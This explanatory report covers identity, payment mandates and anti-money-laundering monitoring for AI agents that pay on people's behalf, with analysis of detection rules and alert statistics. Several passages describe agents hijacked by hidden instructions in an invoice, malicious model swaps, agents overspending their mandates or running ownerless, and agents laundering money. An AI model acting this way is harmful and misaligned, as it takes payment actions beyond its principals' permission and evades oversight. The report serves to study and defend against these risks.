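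5. Revoke the permission. Once the laptop arrives, Maria cancels the mandate. If the agent had started to behave strangely, she could have cancelled its registration too, and any later order would have failed at step 4.

With an ordinary card payment, Maria's bank would see $1,140 going to an electronics shop. Here it also knows that an agent placed the order and that the price was within her limit. A check like this could have stopped the purchase of the $31 eggs if the journalist had signed a mandate requiring confirmation for every purchase.

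The agent also has to check the seller. Lin and colleagues point out that Maria's agent might pay an impostor unless it has a trustworthy directory of merchants and a way to verify the shop's agent.

### Binding an identity to an agent

Chan and colleagues call the second step identity binding, which they define as authenticating someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, since a number plate lets the authorities find a driver without displaying the driver's name.

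Maria has to be linked to her agent instance, which is Chan and colleagues' term for one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Linking her to the underlying AI model would be useless, because thousands of people may use agents built on the same model. More than one party may have to answer for an instance. At a larger firm, these could include the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company itself.

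Banks know which customer has logged in, so they can already attribute whatever an agent does in that session to the customer. Chan and colleagues see bigger gaps at the many online services that know their users only by a pseudonym, and between agents that deal directly with each other, where nothing comparable to a bank login exists. An agent could label its messages with its principal's identity, but someone could remove the label. A trusted intermediary could instead hold the identity and release it only when needed, for example for a lawsuit.

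Agents that delegate to other agents are harder to tie to a responsible person. Suppose Maria's agent asks a specialist shopping agent to place the order. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, laws and papers, says that each handover must narrow the permission, so the second agent should be able to spend $1,200 at most. OAuth 2.0, the web standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, handles one handover well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a bank or shop verify every link back to the person who started the chain.

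### Signed mandates and the IMF's three layers

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for payments by agents, covers the third and fourth steps. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that it ties each action an agent initiates to a digitally signed mandate, which specifies who is acting, what they may do, up to what limit and under what conditions. The firm that authorises the payment can then rely on what the user agreed to instead of a language model's interpretation of what the user wanted.

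The signature makes tampering detectable. If Maria's agent changed $1,200 to $2,000, her signature would no longer match the text and the bank would reject the mandate. This protection depends on Maria keeping her signing key where the agent cannot reach it, because an agent that can sign as Maria can write its own mandates.

Davidovic and Tourpe fit mandates into a wider design. Language models are probabilistic, so the same request can produce different answers. Payment systems need to give the same answer every time, partly because a completed payment may be legally final. Their design therefore divides a payment into three layers and keeps the AI in the first.

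| Layer | What happens there | In Maria's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and orchestration | An AI model interprets the request, searches, compares and proposes a payment | The agent compares laptops and chooses one for $1,140 |
| Control and authorisation | Fixed rules test the proposal against the mandate, fraud limits, AML filters and sanctions lists | The bank's software confirms the shop, price and date |
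| Settlement | The card network or bank system moves the money without reinterpreting the order | The shop gets paid |

If a proposal fails in the second layer, the software rejects it or sends it back to the agent to revise. AI models may inform the rules, for instance by scoring how suspicious a payment looks, but they do not authorise anything. People still set the thresholds and sanctions lists. Davidovic and Tourpe present this design as a principle for designers, not a description of how all payment systems work today.

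The main benefit is that no failure in the first layer can change the limits in the second, which makes those limits a much stronger guarantee than telling the model to be careful. Even if an agent hallucinated a discount or relied on a deceptive web page, it still could not spend $1,201.

But fixed rules can only check the conditions someone has written into them. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a buyer who asks an agent for the latest book on some topic, from any platform, at the best price. Payment software could enforce a price cap on that purchase, but it could not easily check whether the book was the latest or the price the best. Mandates therefore protect principals less as they give their agents more freedom, because the second layer has less to check.

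Mandates also fit poorly with existing law. Davidovic and Tourpe note that one mandate may cover many payments that the customer did not individually order. They think the law will need a broader concept of authorisation, and that questions of consent and liability will remain open until then.

The same idea can work without a bank. Davidovic and Tourpe describe programmable cryptocurrency wallets with built-in spending limits and lists of permitted recipients. These could be a real improvement for careful owners of self-hosted wallets. But whoever sets up the wallet decides whether it has limits, so this approach would not restrain an agent whose owner set none, or an agent that created its own wallet.

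### What payment firms have agreed and what regulators require

Visa has its Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard has Verifiable Intent, and Ant International has the Agentic Mobile Protocol, but a shop that accepts several kinds of payment does not want to learn a different identity scheme for each. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*, Ant's version gives each agent a digital identity, certifies what it may do and adds a trust rating.

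In September 2026, the three companies began joint work meant to make these schemes recognise one another. According to Ant International's announcement (2026), the companies would link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business. They would also share requirements for certifying that agents are secure and behave as expected, and keep monitoring certified agents using both identity and transaction data.

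Mutual recognition here is limited because each network keeps its own verification and payment decisions. Visa could recognise an agent that Mastercard had certified and still decline its purchase. So far the companies have committed only to exploring common principles, and they published no specification or timetable with the announcement. Part of the work will go through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and will build on SAFR, a framework for AI agents in finance.

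Regulators have required much less than they have discussed. Otsuka and colleagues compared the rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026. They found that none had established who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Most of the binding rules in their comparison concern other things, such as labelling AI-generated content. The digital identity wallets that the EU is introducing are for citizens, not agents. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, only a concept paper and a standards initiative. Japan's AI law imposes no binding obligations, and Singapore has published a governance framework for agents.

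None of the main instruments listed requires a bank to find out which agent initiated a payment. A bank's firm duty is still to know its customer. In November 2026, financial officials were still asking how a bank could check an agent's authority, so banks probably won't be required to do so soon.

### Who gets to know the principal's name

Someone has to know that Maria is behind her agent, but the shop that sells her a laptop may not need to know. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual industry approach as "no anonymous agents". Vendors register each agent, bind it to a verified person or organisation and keep a continuous record of its actions. Depending on the scheme, the platform's operator, the other party to a deal or the general public can see who is responsible.

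Showing firms the name of the person responsible for an agent helps victims, because a cheated shop would know whom to sue. But it is worse for privacy. One person's agents might buy medicine, book hotels and pay for legal advice, and every firm they dealt with could add the person's name to its files.

He and colleagues helped to build an alternative, a national identity layer for agents in China that its operators planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. They call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government bodies each hold half of the link between agent and person. For an individual it works like this:

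1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the person once, including by a facial check. It gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number but no name.
2. The person registers an agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified principal stands behind the agent.
3. When the agent uses a service that demands accountability, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The service learns that the agent has a verified principal, but not who it is, and keeps the proof as evidence.
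4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel the Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the Ministry to match it to a name.

The Ministry records only the person and the Center records only the agents, so a thief who stole either database could not match agents to people. Services check a new proof at each call, so cancelling a credential takes effect the next time the agent calls a service.

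He and colleagues concede the obvious objection that both bodies belong to the same state. Nothing technical stops the authorities from compelling both halves without good reason, the system does not notify the person traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two sets of logs to audit a trace from start to finish. They also admit that a cryptographic design requiring several independent parties to cooperate would resist abuse better. They conclude that such a system is appropriate only where courts credibly restrain the authorities, but decline to say whether China meets that condition.

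The design has drawbacks for businesses too. A shop that bans a dishonest agent cannot ban its owner, who can register another. A victim cannot find the owner without going through the authorities. And a company that relays cryptocurrency payments could not tell from the credentials that twenty of the agents it served belonged to one person. Maria's bank would be less affected, since it already knows her as its customer.

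He and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between the two approaches. Chan and colleagues had already suggested letting an intermediary hold identities, and Lin and colleagues propose a public blockchain register that links agents to users without exposing the users' real identities. Ant International promises "clear attribution of agent activity" in its announcement but does not specify which firms would see the user's name. Letting a bank see it would be enough for most AML purposes, because the bank has to file reports.

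### How well identity checks work on people

All these schemes start by verifying a principal, so they depend on how well firms verify people and companies now. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in field experiments, which are more informative than most evidence on AML because the firms did not know they were being tested.

The first experiments targeted company-formation agents, which are human-run businesses that set up companies for others. A criminal can use these businesses to obtain a shell company, which has no real business but can own assets and hold a bank account. International rules require that authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner, so the formation agent should ask for identification.

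In 2010–11 the researchers sent 7,146 enquiries to almost 3,800 of these firms in more than 170 jurisdictions (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company in order to limit liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and how much the email revealed, so some customers looked harmless and others risky. The riskier roles included would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers, according to Griffith University's *Global Shell Games* (2012). In every email, the customer asked what identity documents the firm needed.

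The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 enquiries.

| Response to the enquiry | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated copy of photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for photo identification without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company with no photo identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

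In the first round, 22% of the firms' replies offered a company without asking for identification. In the second round, about a quarter did. Findley and colleagues caution that the two groups of firms were not the same, so the apparent increase may not be real. But ten years of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement.

It was easier to find a firm that required no identification in the rich countries that wrote the rules than in the tax havens they criticise. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 10 firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD to find one, compared with more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American firms usually ignored the emails, but 274 of their 660 replies (42%) offered an untraceable company.

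Regulators watch banks closely and fine them heavily, so banks might be expected to take more care. For the later study, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and asked for accounts at about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how they varied the risk. Companies in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Others came from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, which are known for secrecy; from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which have a reputation for corruption; or from Pakistan, to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. The researchers also varied each company's stated annual revenue, from $500,000 to $30 million.

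Under the rules, banks should scrutinize riskier customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high- and low-risk companies, if at all. Signs of terrorist financing did lead banks to refuse or not reply more often. But about a third of all responses that asked for further documents did not say that the documents had to identify the company's real owner, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

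Findley and colleagues think the more likely reason is that banks follow routines, handling every enquiry in much the same way whatever its content. Greed does not seem to explain the results, because the banks were no keener on companies with $30 million in revenue than on those with $500,000. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports that the researchers predicted this routine behaviour before running the experiment, while the scholars they surveyed expected banks to respond to risk. It also cites a British regulator's review in which more than half of the banks had failed to carry out required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

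The experiments measured only how firms answered emails, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the request. Even so, the results point to two problems for KYA. Even a flawless cryptographic link between an agent and a shell company leads an investigator only to the company, not to the person who controls it. And a bank that handles all customers by routine might well treat "uses an AI agent" as just another checklist item.

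Agents could also make weak checks easier to exploit. Writing to ten firms to find a careless one takes a person a morning, but software can do it with almost no effort. If each enquiry has an independent 10% chance of finding a firm that asks for no identification, 50 enquiries have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

Even a properly conducted check can verify the wrong person. He and colleagues expect criminals to recruit, pay or coerce real people into registering agents on their behalf, because every real-name registration system so far has produced a black market in verified accounts. The Chinese system may be especially vulnerable, because someone who passes the facial check once can register any number of agents. An investigator who traced one of these agents would find a real person, but that person might be a student who had sold the use of their identity for a small fee.

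### The American retreat on company ownership

A government record of who owns each company would make it harder to hide a principal behind a shell company. The United States created such a record but later exempted nearly all companies from reporting their owners.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, for a secure database open only to investigators and other authorised users. FinCEN began collecting the information in January 2024. After several lawsuits, it issued an interim rule in March 2025 that exempted all American companies and individuals. GAO reports that this cut the number of companies covered from about 32.5 million to about 124,000.

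Investigators then had little reason to use the database. Searches by the six agencies in a pilot programme had already dropped sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. Three of the agencies left the pilot. By June 2026, FinCEN had not finalised the rule or set a firm date for doing so.

In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opens a new account. A business that gives each of its agents a separate account might therefore have to identify its owners less often than before.

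The loss may be smaller than it looks from the numbers, because a register is useful only if its entries are accurate. Findley and colleagues describe the British register, which required owners to declare themselves but did not ask for proof. Its entries included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Still, the loss comes at a bad time for KYA schemes, which are meant to trace an agent to a responsible business, because it has become harder in the United States to find out who is behind the business.

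### What a valid credential cannot show

Even if every check succeeds and the bank knows that Maria's agent placed the order, it does not know whether Maria would be happy with the laptop. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can behave differently even when given the same input. If the agent misunderstood Maria and bought a laptop too weak for design work, or was misled by a planted review into choosing an overpriced one from a permitted shop, it would still have followed its mandate exactly, and the bank would still see valid signatures.

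The software behind a credential can also change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster who registers an agent, lets it build up a good reputation and then secretly swaps its AI model for a malicious one. The paper proposes checking a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what its owner declared. Lin and colleagues propose a stricter method, in which the agent supplies a cryptographic proof that it is running the program its owner registered. Both methods would make a swap harder to hide, but they wouldn't help much if the original program was badly designed or followed a hijacker's instructions as readily as its owner's.

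Valid credentials also cannot show that no uncredentialed agents exist. Registration brings limits and scrutiny, so people have less reason to register the more they have to hide. Participation is low even among ordinary businesses. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, which do not reveal which agent did what, and others let agents use employees' credentials.

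A firm could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a credential. In China, where registration is voluntary, He and colleagues expect such refusals to build pressure to register. But a firm can demand a credential only from visitors it knows to be agents. An unregistered agent can avoid the demand by posing as a person, most simply by using a person's login.

Banks identify online customers indirectly, by checking for things that only the customer should have, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If these are correct, the bank's website gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that the browser sends with every later request. Software with the password and access to the codes can obtain a token just as the customer would. An agent working inside the customer's own browser may not need the password or codes, because the customer has already logged in. Its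 requests then come from the usual device and internet address with a valid token. A facial scan at login would not solve the problem, because it shows only that the customer was there at the start of the session.

If Maria let an unregistered agent use her login, the bank's records would show that Maria logged in and bought a laptop. The bank would at least have a verified person to hold responsible, but it would not know that there was a mandate to check, and it could not apply any rule meant only for agents. If Maria later said that she had never agreed to the purchase, the bank could not tell from the login records whether she had bought the laptop herself, her agent had exceeded its instructions, or a thief had stolen her password.

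## Writing detection rules for agent behaviour

When a bank cannot tell from login records whether a person or an agent placed an order, it can still use monitoring software to search the payments for suspicious patterns. Someone must first describe those patterns. AML specialists call such a description a typology. A typology library collects many typologies, usually with the cases they are based on and a list of red flags, which are signs that a bank could notice.

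### Who compiles typologies

Public bodies are well placed to write typologies because they see cases from many firms. FATF publishes international typologies. The Egmont Group, a network of national FIUs, collects cases from its members and in November 2026 invited bids to produce a fourth book of award-winning cases. CTIF-CFI, the Belgian FIU, lists other Egmont publications, including a bulletin on email fraud against businesses, a set of indicators for corruption and 20 anonymised cases compiled with FATF.

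National FIUs also write for firms in their own countries. AUSTRAC's *New intelligence highlights emerging financial crime threats* announces the Australian FIU's 2026 updates on money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, an index of the American FIU's publications, covers subjects including oil smuggling, the antiquities trade and cheques stolen from the mail. FinCEN suggests firms use this material to improve their monitoring systems. It also issues some non-public advisories.

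Regulators then pass typologies on to the firms they supervise. In its notice *FATF Publications* (2026), for example, Singapore's Ministry of Law sent the dealers it regulates two FATF reports, one of them on AI.

### From a fraud conviction to a software rule

A FinCEN alert (2026) on student aid fraud shows how a crime becomes a detection rule. American colleges deduct tuition from a student's federal aid and refund the rest for living expenses. Fraud rings enrol people who never intend to study, then collect the refunds. In one case, a woman from Fayetteville, North Carolina, applied for aid in the names of about 80 accomplices between about 2016 and 2023, and faked their attendance and coursework. The government paid more than $3.5 million, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

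FinCEN combined cases like this with banks' reports and information from law enforcement and foreign FIUs. In the resulting typology, refunds arrive in accounts with no visible connection to the named students, then leave quickly through transfers or cryptocurrency purchases. FinCEN drew nine red flags from this, including an account that receives several refunds for no apparent lawful purpose, especially when the people named in the payment references have no connection to the customer.

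A bank cannot put that description straight into its software. FinCEN gives no numbers, so the bank has to choose them. An illustrative rule might have these parts:

- a time window of 90 days, which is about one college term;
- an amount, such as three or more refunds in different names that total at least $5,000, with 80% of the money leaving within two days of arrival;
- a comparison group, here the other personal accounts that received a student refund that term, of which no more than 1% had refunds in as many names.

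The software can recognise many of the refunds because the payment reference may contain the word "refund", the college's name and sometimes the student's.

The software raises an alert if an account receives $2,100, $1,900 and $2,300 over five weeks, each for a student with a different surname, and each sum leaves the next day. But a stepfather who collects refunds for three children and forwards the money to them would trigger the same alert. FinCEN warns that no single red flag is decisive, and tells banks to consider the customer's history, normal business practice and any other flags. Software also cannot tell from payment data whether a transfer has "no apparent lawful purpose", so the employee who reviews the alert has to judge that.

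The bank must also decide whether the rule should examine transactions, accounts or clients, since Jensen and Iosifidis point out that software can raise an alarm on any of these. Each refund looks ordinary as a transaction, and the three names appear together only in the account's history. Checking one account's history may still not be enough, because more sophisticated fraud rings now pay criminal brokers to open a separate account for each refund. FinCEN has another red flag for this, batches of accounts opened online within a short time, but a bank can use it only by comparing accounts.

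FinCEN also asks banks to include a key term when they report this fraud. The term makes the reports easier to find later, and they could provide cases for an updated typology.

### Rules that depend on human habits

Many monitoring rules work because people have routines and physical limits. People sleep, so a burst of payments at 3 a.m. may mean a thief has the card. They take time to shop, so fifty payments in an hour are odd. Most use only a few devices, so a new one may be a warning. The amounts they spend and receive roughly fit their job and income, so a bank might look more closely at a retired teacher who starts receiving large transfers from abroad.

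In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a RUSI paper on sanctions evasion, Arnold (2026) writes that banks' systems for checking customers are "still very much focused on detecting suspicious human activities". KPMG's article *Your money, their agent* makes a similar point about payments. Agents can split their activity into thousands of small steps at any hour, which strains thresholds that banks set with people in mind.

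Suppose Maria, the designer, asks her agent to collect reference images for a client overnight. Between 1 and 4 a.m. the agent makes 400 payments of 10 cents each, using stablecoins that Maria holds with a regulated company. She normally makes about 15 payments a week, during working hours and from her laptop. The agent pays at an unusual time, far more often and from a data centre, so three rules raise alerts even though Maria meant to spend the $40. Only the rule about job and income raises no alert, since designers often buy images.

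Device rules are also less reliable when one company runs agents for many customers. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 review of emerging risks, reports that some FIUs tell firms to look for different parties using the same device. FinCEN's student aid alert likewise lists several accounts accessed from one device or internet address as a warning sign. Thousands of honest customers could match these descriptions because their agents run in the same data centre.

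KPMG suggests nine red flags for agents. The first is round-the-clock activity with bursts of tiny payments unusual for the customer, but this also describes Maria's honest agent. The list is a reasonable source of ideas, but KPMG cites no cases or tests to support it.

### Why a separate baseline for agents can hide misuse

A bank could avoid these false alarms by comparing agents only with other agents. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of about 8.2 million transactions in which Larik and Haider sorted bank clients into clusters with similar behaviour. The researchers then scored each new payment against the sizes and frequencies usual in that client's cluster. If a bank put agent-run accounts in their own cluster, Maria's 400 payments might look normal.

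Unfortunately, a lot of misuse would look normal too. Suppose a bank raises an alert when an account's daily number of payments is more than three standard deviations above its group's average. With invented but plausible numbers, the effect is:

| Comparison group | Average payments a day | Standard deviation | Alert above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts run by people | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Accounts run by agents | 200 | 300 | 1,100 |

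A rule that sets one payment limit for a whole group of agents will set it too high for some of them if the group mixes agents that shop twice a week with agents that buy data every few seconds. An attacker could hijack an agent that normally makes 50 payments a day and add another 1,000 without causing an alert.

Launderers could exploit this. FATF describes a scenario in which a professional launderer's agents make online purchases, gamble and send tiny payments through a series of accounts when the risk of detection is lowest. These payments would stand out less in a group where thousands of tiny payments are normal. A launderer might also register an account as agent-run to get the looser limits.

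A bank should probably change only the rules that agents have an innocent reason to break. For registered agents, it could drop the rule about night-time payments and compare each agent's payment frequency with that of other agents doing the same job. It should keep its rules about total spending, new recipients and money that leaves as soon as it arrives, because operating around the clock does not explain any of those.

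### Candidate rules for agents

The rules in the table are illustrations, with invented numbers, for the four kinds of trouble that a bank might want to find.

| Target | Illustrative rule | Data needed and who holds it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person using an agent for crime | An agent-run account receives money from 20 new payers in a week, and 90% of it leaves within an hour | The bank has the payments, and knows that an agent runs the account if the customer registered it | The agent is collecting money for a group holiday and paying the hotel |
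| An agent spending outside its mandate | In one day, an agent makes several payments to one seller that are each under its limit per purchase but together exceed twice that limit | The bank has the payments. The principal has the mandate, as does any firm that checks it | The shop split one order into several charges |
| A hijacked agent | An agent pays a regular supplier at bank details it has never used before | The bank has the old and new details. The principal or the agent's provider has the invoice | The supplier has changed banks |
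| A hijacked or ownerless agent | Over 30 days, more than 20% of an agent's spending goes on computing power that its stated purpose does not require | The bank or registration scheme has the stated purpose. The bank sees the seller, and the computing company knows what it sold | A tool that the agent uses has started charging for computing time |
| An ownerless agent | An agent keeps spending for 90 days after the principal's last known activity, and two requests for confirmation go unanswered | The bank has logins and replies. The agent's provider has the principal's instructions | The owner is happy with the agent and ignores the bank's emails |

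Arnold argues that AI is mainly making sanctions evasion faster and larger in scale, and that evaders still need intermediaries, secrecy and complicated company structures. If the same is true of other financial crime, banks can reuse many of their existing detection rules for criminals who use AI agents.

The mandate rule covers payments that pass every individual check. If Maria allowed purchases of up to $200 and forgot to set a total, her agent could make six purchases of $190 from one shop in an afternoon and spend $1,140. The rule mostly makes up for badly written mandates. A principal who sets a total as well as a limit per purchase gets better protection, because the software blocks spending over the total before the money leaves.

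The supplier rule comes from a hypothetical case in RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*. A small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details. The amount and the supplier's name may look normal, but the bank can see that the account number has changed. This is probably the most useful of the five rules, because the bank already has the key data and criminals have long used false invoices to trick human employees in the same way. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified details from wider freedom to choose recipients. If the mandate made the same distinction, the bank would have good grounds to question the payment.

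KPMG suggests a more direct sign of hijacking: the agent goes beyond its permitted actions soon after reading untrusted material, such as an email or web page. This could work well for the agent's provider, which may have a record of what the agent read, but a bank normally has no such record.

A hijacker who bought computing time from an honest company would avoid the supplier rule. The computing rule might detect the purchase, but a bank that sees $300 go to a cloud company does not know what ran on the servers. Arnold proposes that cloud companies verify their customers as banks do. That would attach a name to the purchase but would not show whether the agent needed the computing time. Checking spending against the agent's stated purpose may not help much either, because any purchase could fit a purpose as broad as "general assistance".

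The rule about silent principals is the hardest to get right. It requires the owner to respond, because the bank cannot tell from payments alone whether anyone is still in charge. But an agent with access to the owner's login and email could answer for them, so the bank would need a response that the agent couldn't give, such as a fingerprint check on the owner's phone. A video face check would be less reliable, since FATF reports that criminals use deepfakes, realistic AI-made images and video, to get past identity checks.

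Arnold describes a more dangerous version of the same problem, in which agents in a sanctions-evasion network keep moving money after police have arrested the people in charge. The arrests would at least give investigators a date before and after which to compare payments. If payments continued as before while everyone known to control the account was in custody, either software or an unknown accomplice was making them.

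### Writing rules without confirmed cases

FinCEN based its student aid red flags on convictions and bank reports, but the agent rules are not based on a comparable set of cases. FATF describes AI agents that recruit people to lend out their bank accounts, spread payments over hundreds of these accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling. It says several of its scenarios come from real cases but does not identify which, so a bank can't tell how much of this has happened. FATF's review lists no red flags for agents, and the indicators it takes from FIUs concern deepfake fraud.

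Some of the missing cases may never come from the courts. The trial of a fraudster who used an agent may reveal how the payments worked. But it is not normally a crime for an agent to overspend its mandate or keep running without an owner, so these cases are unlikely to produce convictions that an FIU could use to write a typology.

The shortage also limits machine learning. A bank can train a model on past payments labelled as laundering or legitimate, but hardly any labelled examples of agent misuse exist. A bank could instead use methods that look for unusual payments without labels. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies of such methods often contain little evaluation. Evaluating them is difficult because counting correct alerts requires knowing which payments were illicit.

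Researchers can get around the lack of labels by simulating payments. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,090,173 artificial transactions, about 0.16% of them laundering. Each simulated customer has a profile based on Australian household statistics and chooses each day when to pay, whom, how much and for what. The paper calls these customers "agents", but they are simple programs that follow fixed rules. Another program then picks some customers and temporarily changes their behaviour to match typologies from AUSTRAC. To imitate structuring, for example, it may split a sum into nearly equal parts below $9,500. Its most elaborate version of layering passes money through five to eight layers of accounts with irregular delays.

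Huda and colleagues knew which payments were laundering, so they could measure their detector's accuracy exactly. It found 97% of the laundering, and 84% of its alerts were correct. These results are good, but the problem was easier than the one a bank faces. The team wrote the laundering patterns itself, and the procedure for generating the data adjusts the simulation until its overall statistics, which can include detection rates, match chosen targets. Huda and colleagues also cite a laundering rate of one in 21,000 transactions at some real banks. The rate in their data was more than 30 times as high, which raises the share of alerts that are correct.

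AMLNet would also be a poor training set for monitoring AI agents, because its customers behave like people. Their payments increase between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and fall at weekends, and housing and food are among their largest expenses. A model trained on them might flag Maria's agent just for making payments at night. Programmers could add customers that never sleep or eat, but they would have to guess how a hijacked or ownerless agent spends money, and the model would learn that guess. Jensen and Iosifidis raise a similar concern about a study by Cao and Do, who added 25 simulated laundering accounts to data from a Vietnamese bank. Cao and Do's method made some of these accounts easy to identify, but the result may depend heavily on how they designed the accounts.

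A bank could use red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, to test its rules against a real agent's behaviour instead of a guess about it. For example, the bank could give an agent a test account, $500 and a mandate to buy office supplies, then send it an invoice with hidden instructions. The bank would know when the hijacking began, so it could check which rules raised an alert and whether the alert came before the money left the account. FATF lists continuous red-teaming and tests with simulated agent behaviour among possible defences, and Arnold recommends that regulators pilot a mandatory red-teaming certification.

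Such exercises would be the best way to test the supplier rule, because they produce realistic payments whose correct classification is known. However, they cover only the attacks testers think of, and they cannot show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. An ownerless agent is also hard to stage, because testers who leave an agent alone for three months still own it and watch what it does.

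Reports of real incidents would show what agents do outside a test. The $31 eggs are a small example in which the purchase and price are known and the customer explained what was wrong. Banks may have similar cases in their dispute files, and KPMG expects more disputes in which customers reject payments that their agents had permission to make. If banks recorded whether an agent was involved, they could compare disputed agent payments with undisputed ones and start to build typologies. For suspected crimes, FinCEN could create a key term for agents, as it did for student aid fraud.

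But disputes come only from customers who notice a payment and object to it. They would be most useful for studying agents that exceed their mandates, and fairly useful for hijackings, since victims usually want their money back. They would be of very little use for studying ownerless agents, because nobody checks the statements.

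## Setting alarm thresholds when misuse is rare

Once a bank has written rules for agents, it has to decide how suspicious an account must look before the software raises an alert. Many monitoring systems give each account or payment a risk score, and the bank chooses a threshold. Staff review whatever scores above the threshold and normally never see the rest. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent customers. People in the industry often say that more than 90% or 95% of AML alerts are false alarms.

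### Where the 95% figure comes from

Papers on AML tend to repeat one another's figures for false positives. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, report that traditional systems often had false positive rates above 95%. Jensen and Iosifidis say that over 98% of alarms can be false, citing an older source. Both numbers appear in *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), a column by the consultant Joshua Fruth for Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence. Fruth says that reviewers close over 95% of alerts as false at the first stage, and that about 98% of alerts never lead to a suspicious activity report. The column gives no source for either number. Fruth worked for a firm that advises banks on AML, which had a commercial reason to describe existing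 systems as wasteful.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of large American banks, provides better support. In 2018 the trade group questioned 19 of its members, with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion. In 2017 these banks reviewed approximately 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). That is about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so about 96% of alerts led to no SAR. This estimate is rough because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs start with a tip from a branch employee.

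The share also depends on the type of business. The accounting firm EY (2018) surveyed banks about their mostly European operations and found that 14% of alerts in retail banking ended in a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses, which trade securities. Many markets businesses went a whole year without an alert that led to a SAR. In corporate banking, data errors caused 15% of alerts, so some banks could remove many false alerts by correcting their records, without changing a threshold.

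### Three meanings of "false"

All these percentages use the same definition of a false positive. In the process chart in PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019), an alert that the analyst does not find suspicious is "treated as a false positive" and gets no further work. So "false" here means that the bank filed no report, and the analyst may have been wrong. PwC also observes that banks often judge analysts by how many alerts they get through, which gives analysts an incentive to close alerts quickly.

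"False" could instead mean that law enforcement was not interested. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey that record this, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to senators in January 2018, reports that fewer than 10% of SARs led to any follow-up, and almost none in some categories. If 4% held for all 640,000 reports, investigators would have followed up on about 25,600 of them, or one for every 625 alerts. But this measure misses some useful reports, because an investigator can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank that filed it. Both figures also come from the banking industry, which wants lighter reporting duties.

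Nobody knows how many alerts are false alarms in the usual sense that there was no crime. The police may ignore a report of a real crime because the sums are small or they are short of staff, and they may follow up a report about someone who turns out to be innocent.

The usual definition of a false positive would work especially badly for AI agents. Under it, a bank would have counted an alert on the $31 eggs as a false positive, even though the agent bought them without permission. A bank that monitors agents needs to record a different outcome, most simply by asking the principal whether they wanted the purchase.

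### Misuse that never raises an alert

Counting false alerts, however a bank defines them, does not show how much misuse the bank missed. Misuse that scores below the threshold triggers no alert and usually leaves no record. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites Interpol for the claim that the financial industry detects only about 2% of global financial crime flows, but any such estimate depends on a guess at the total.

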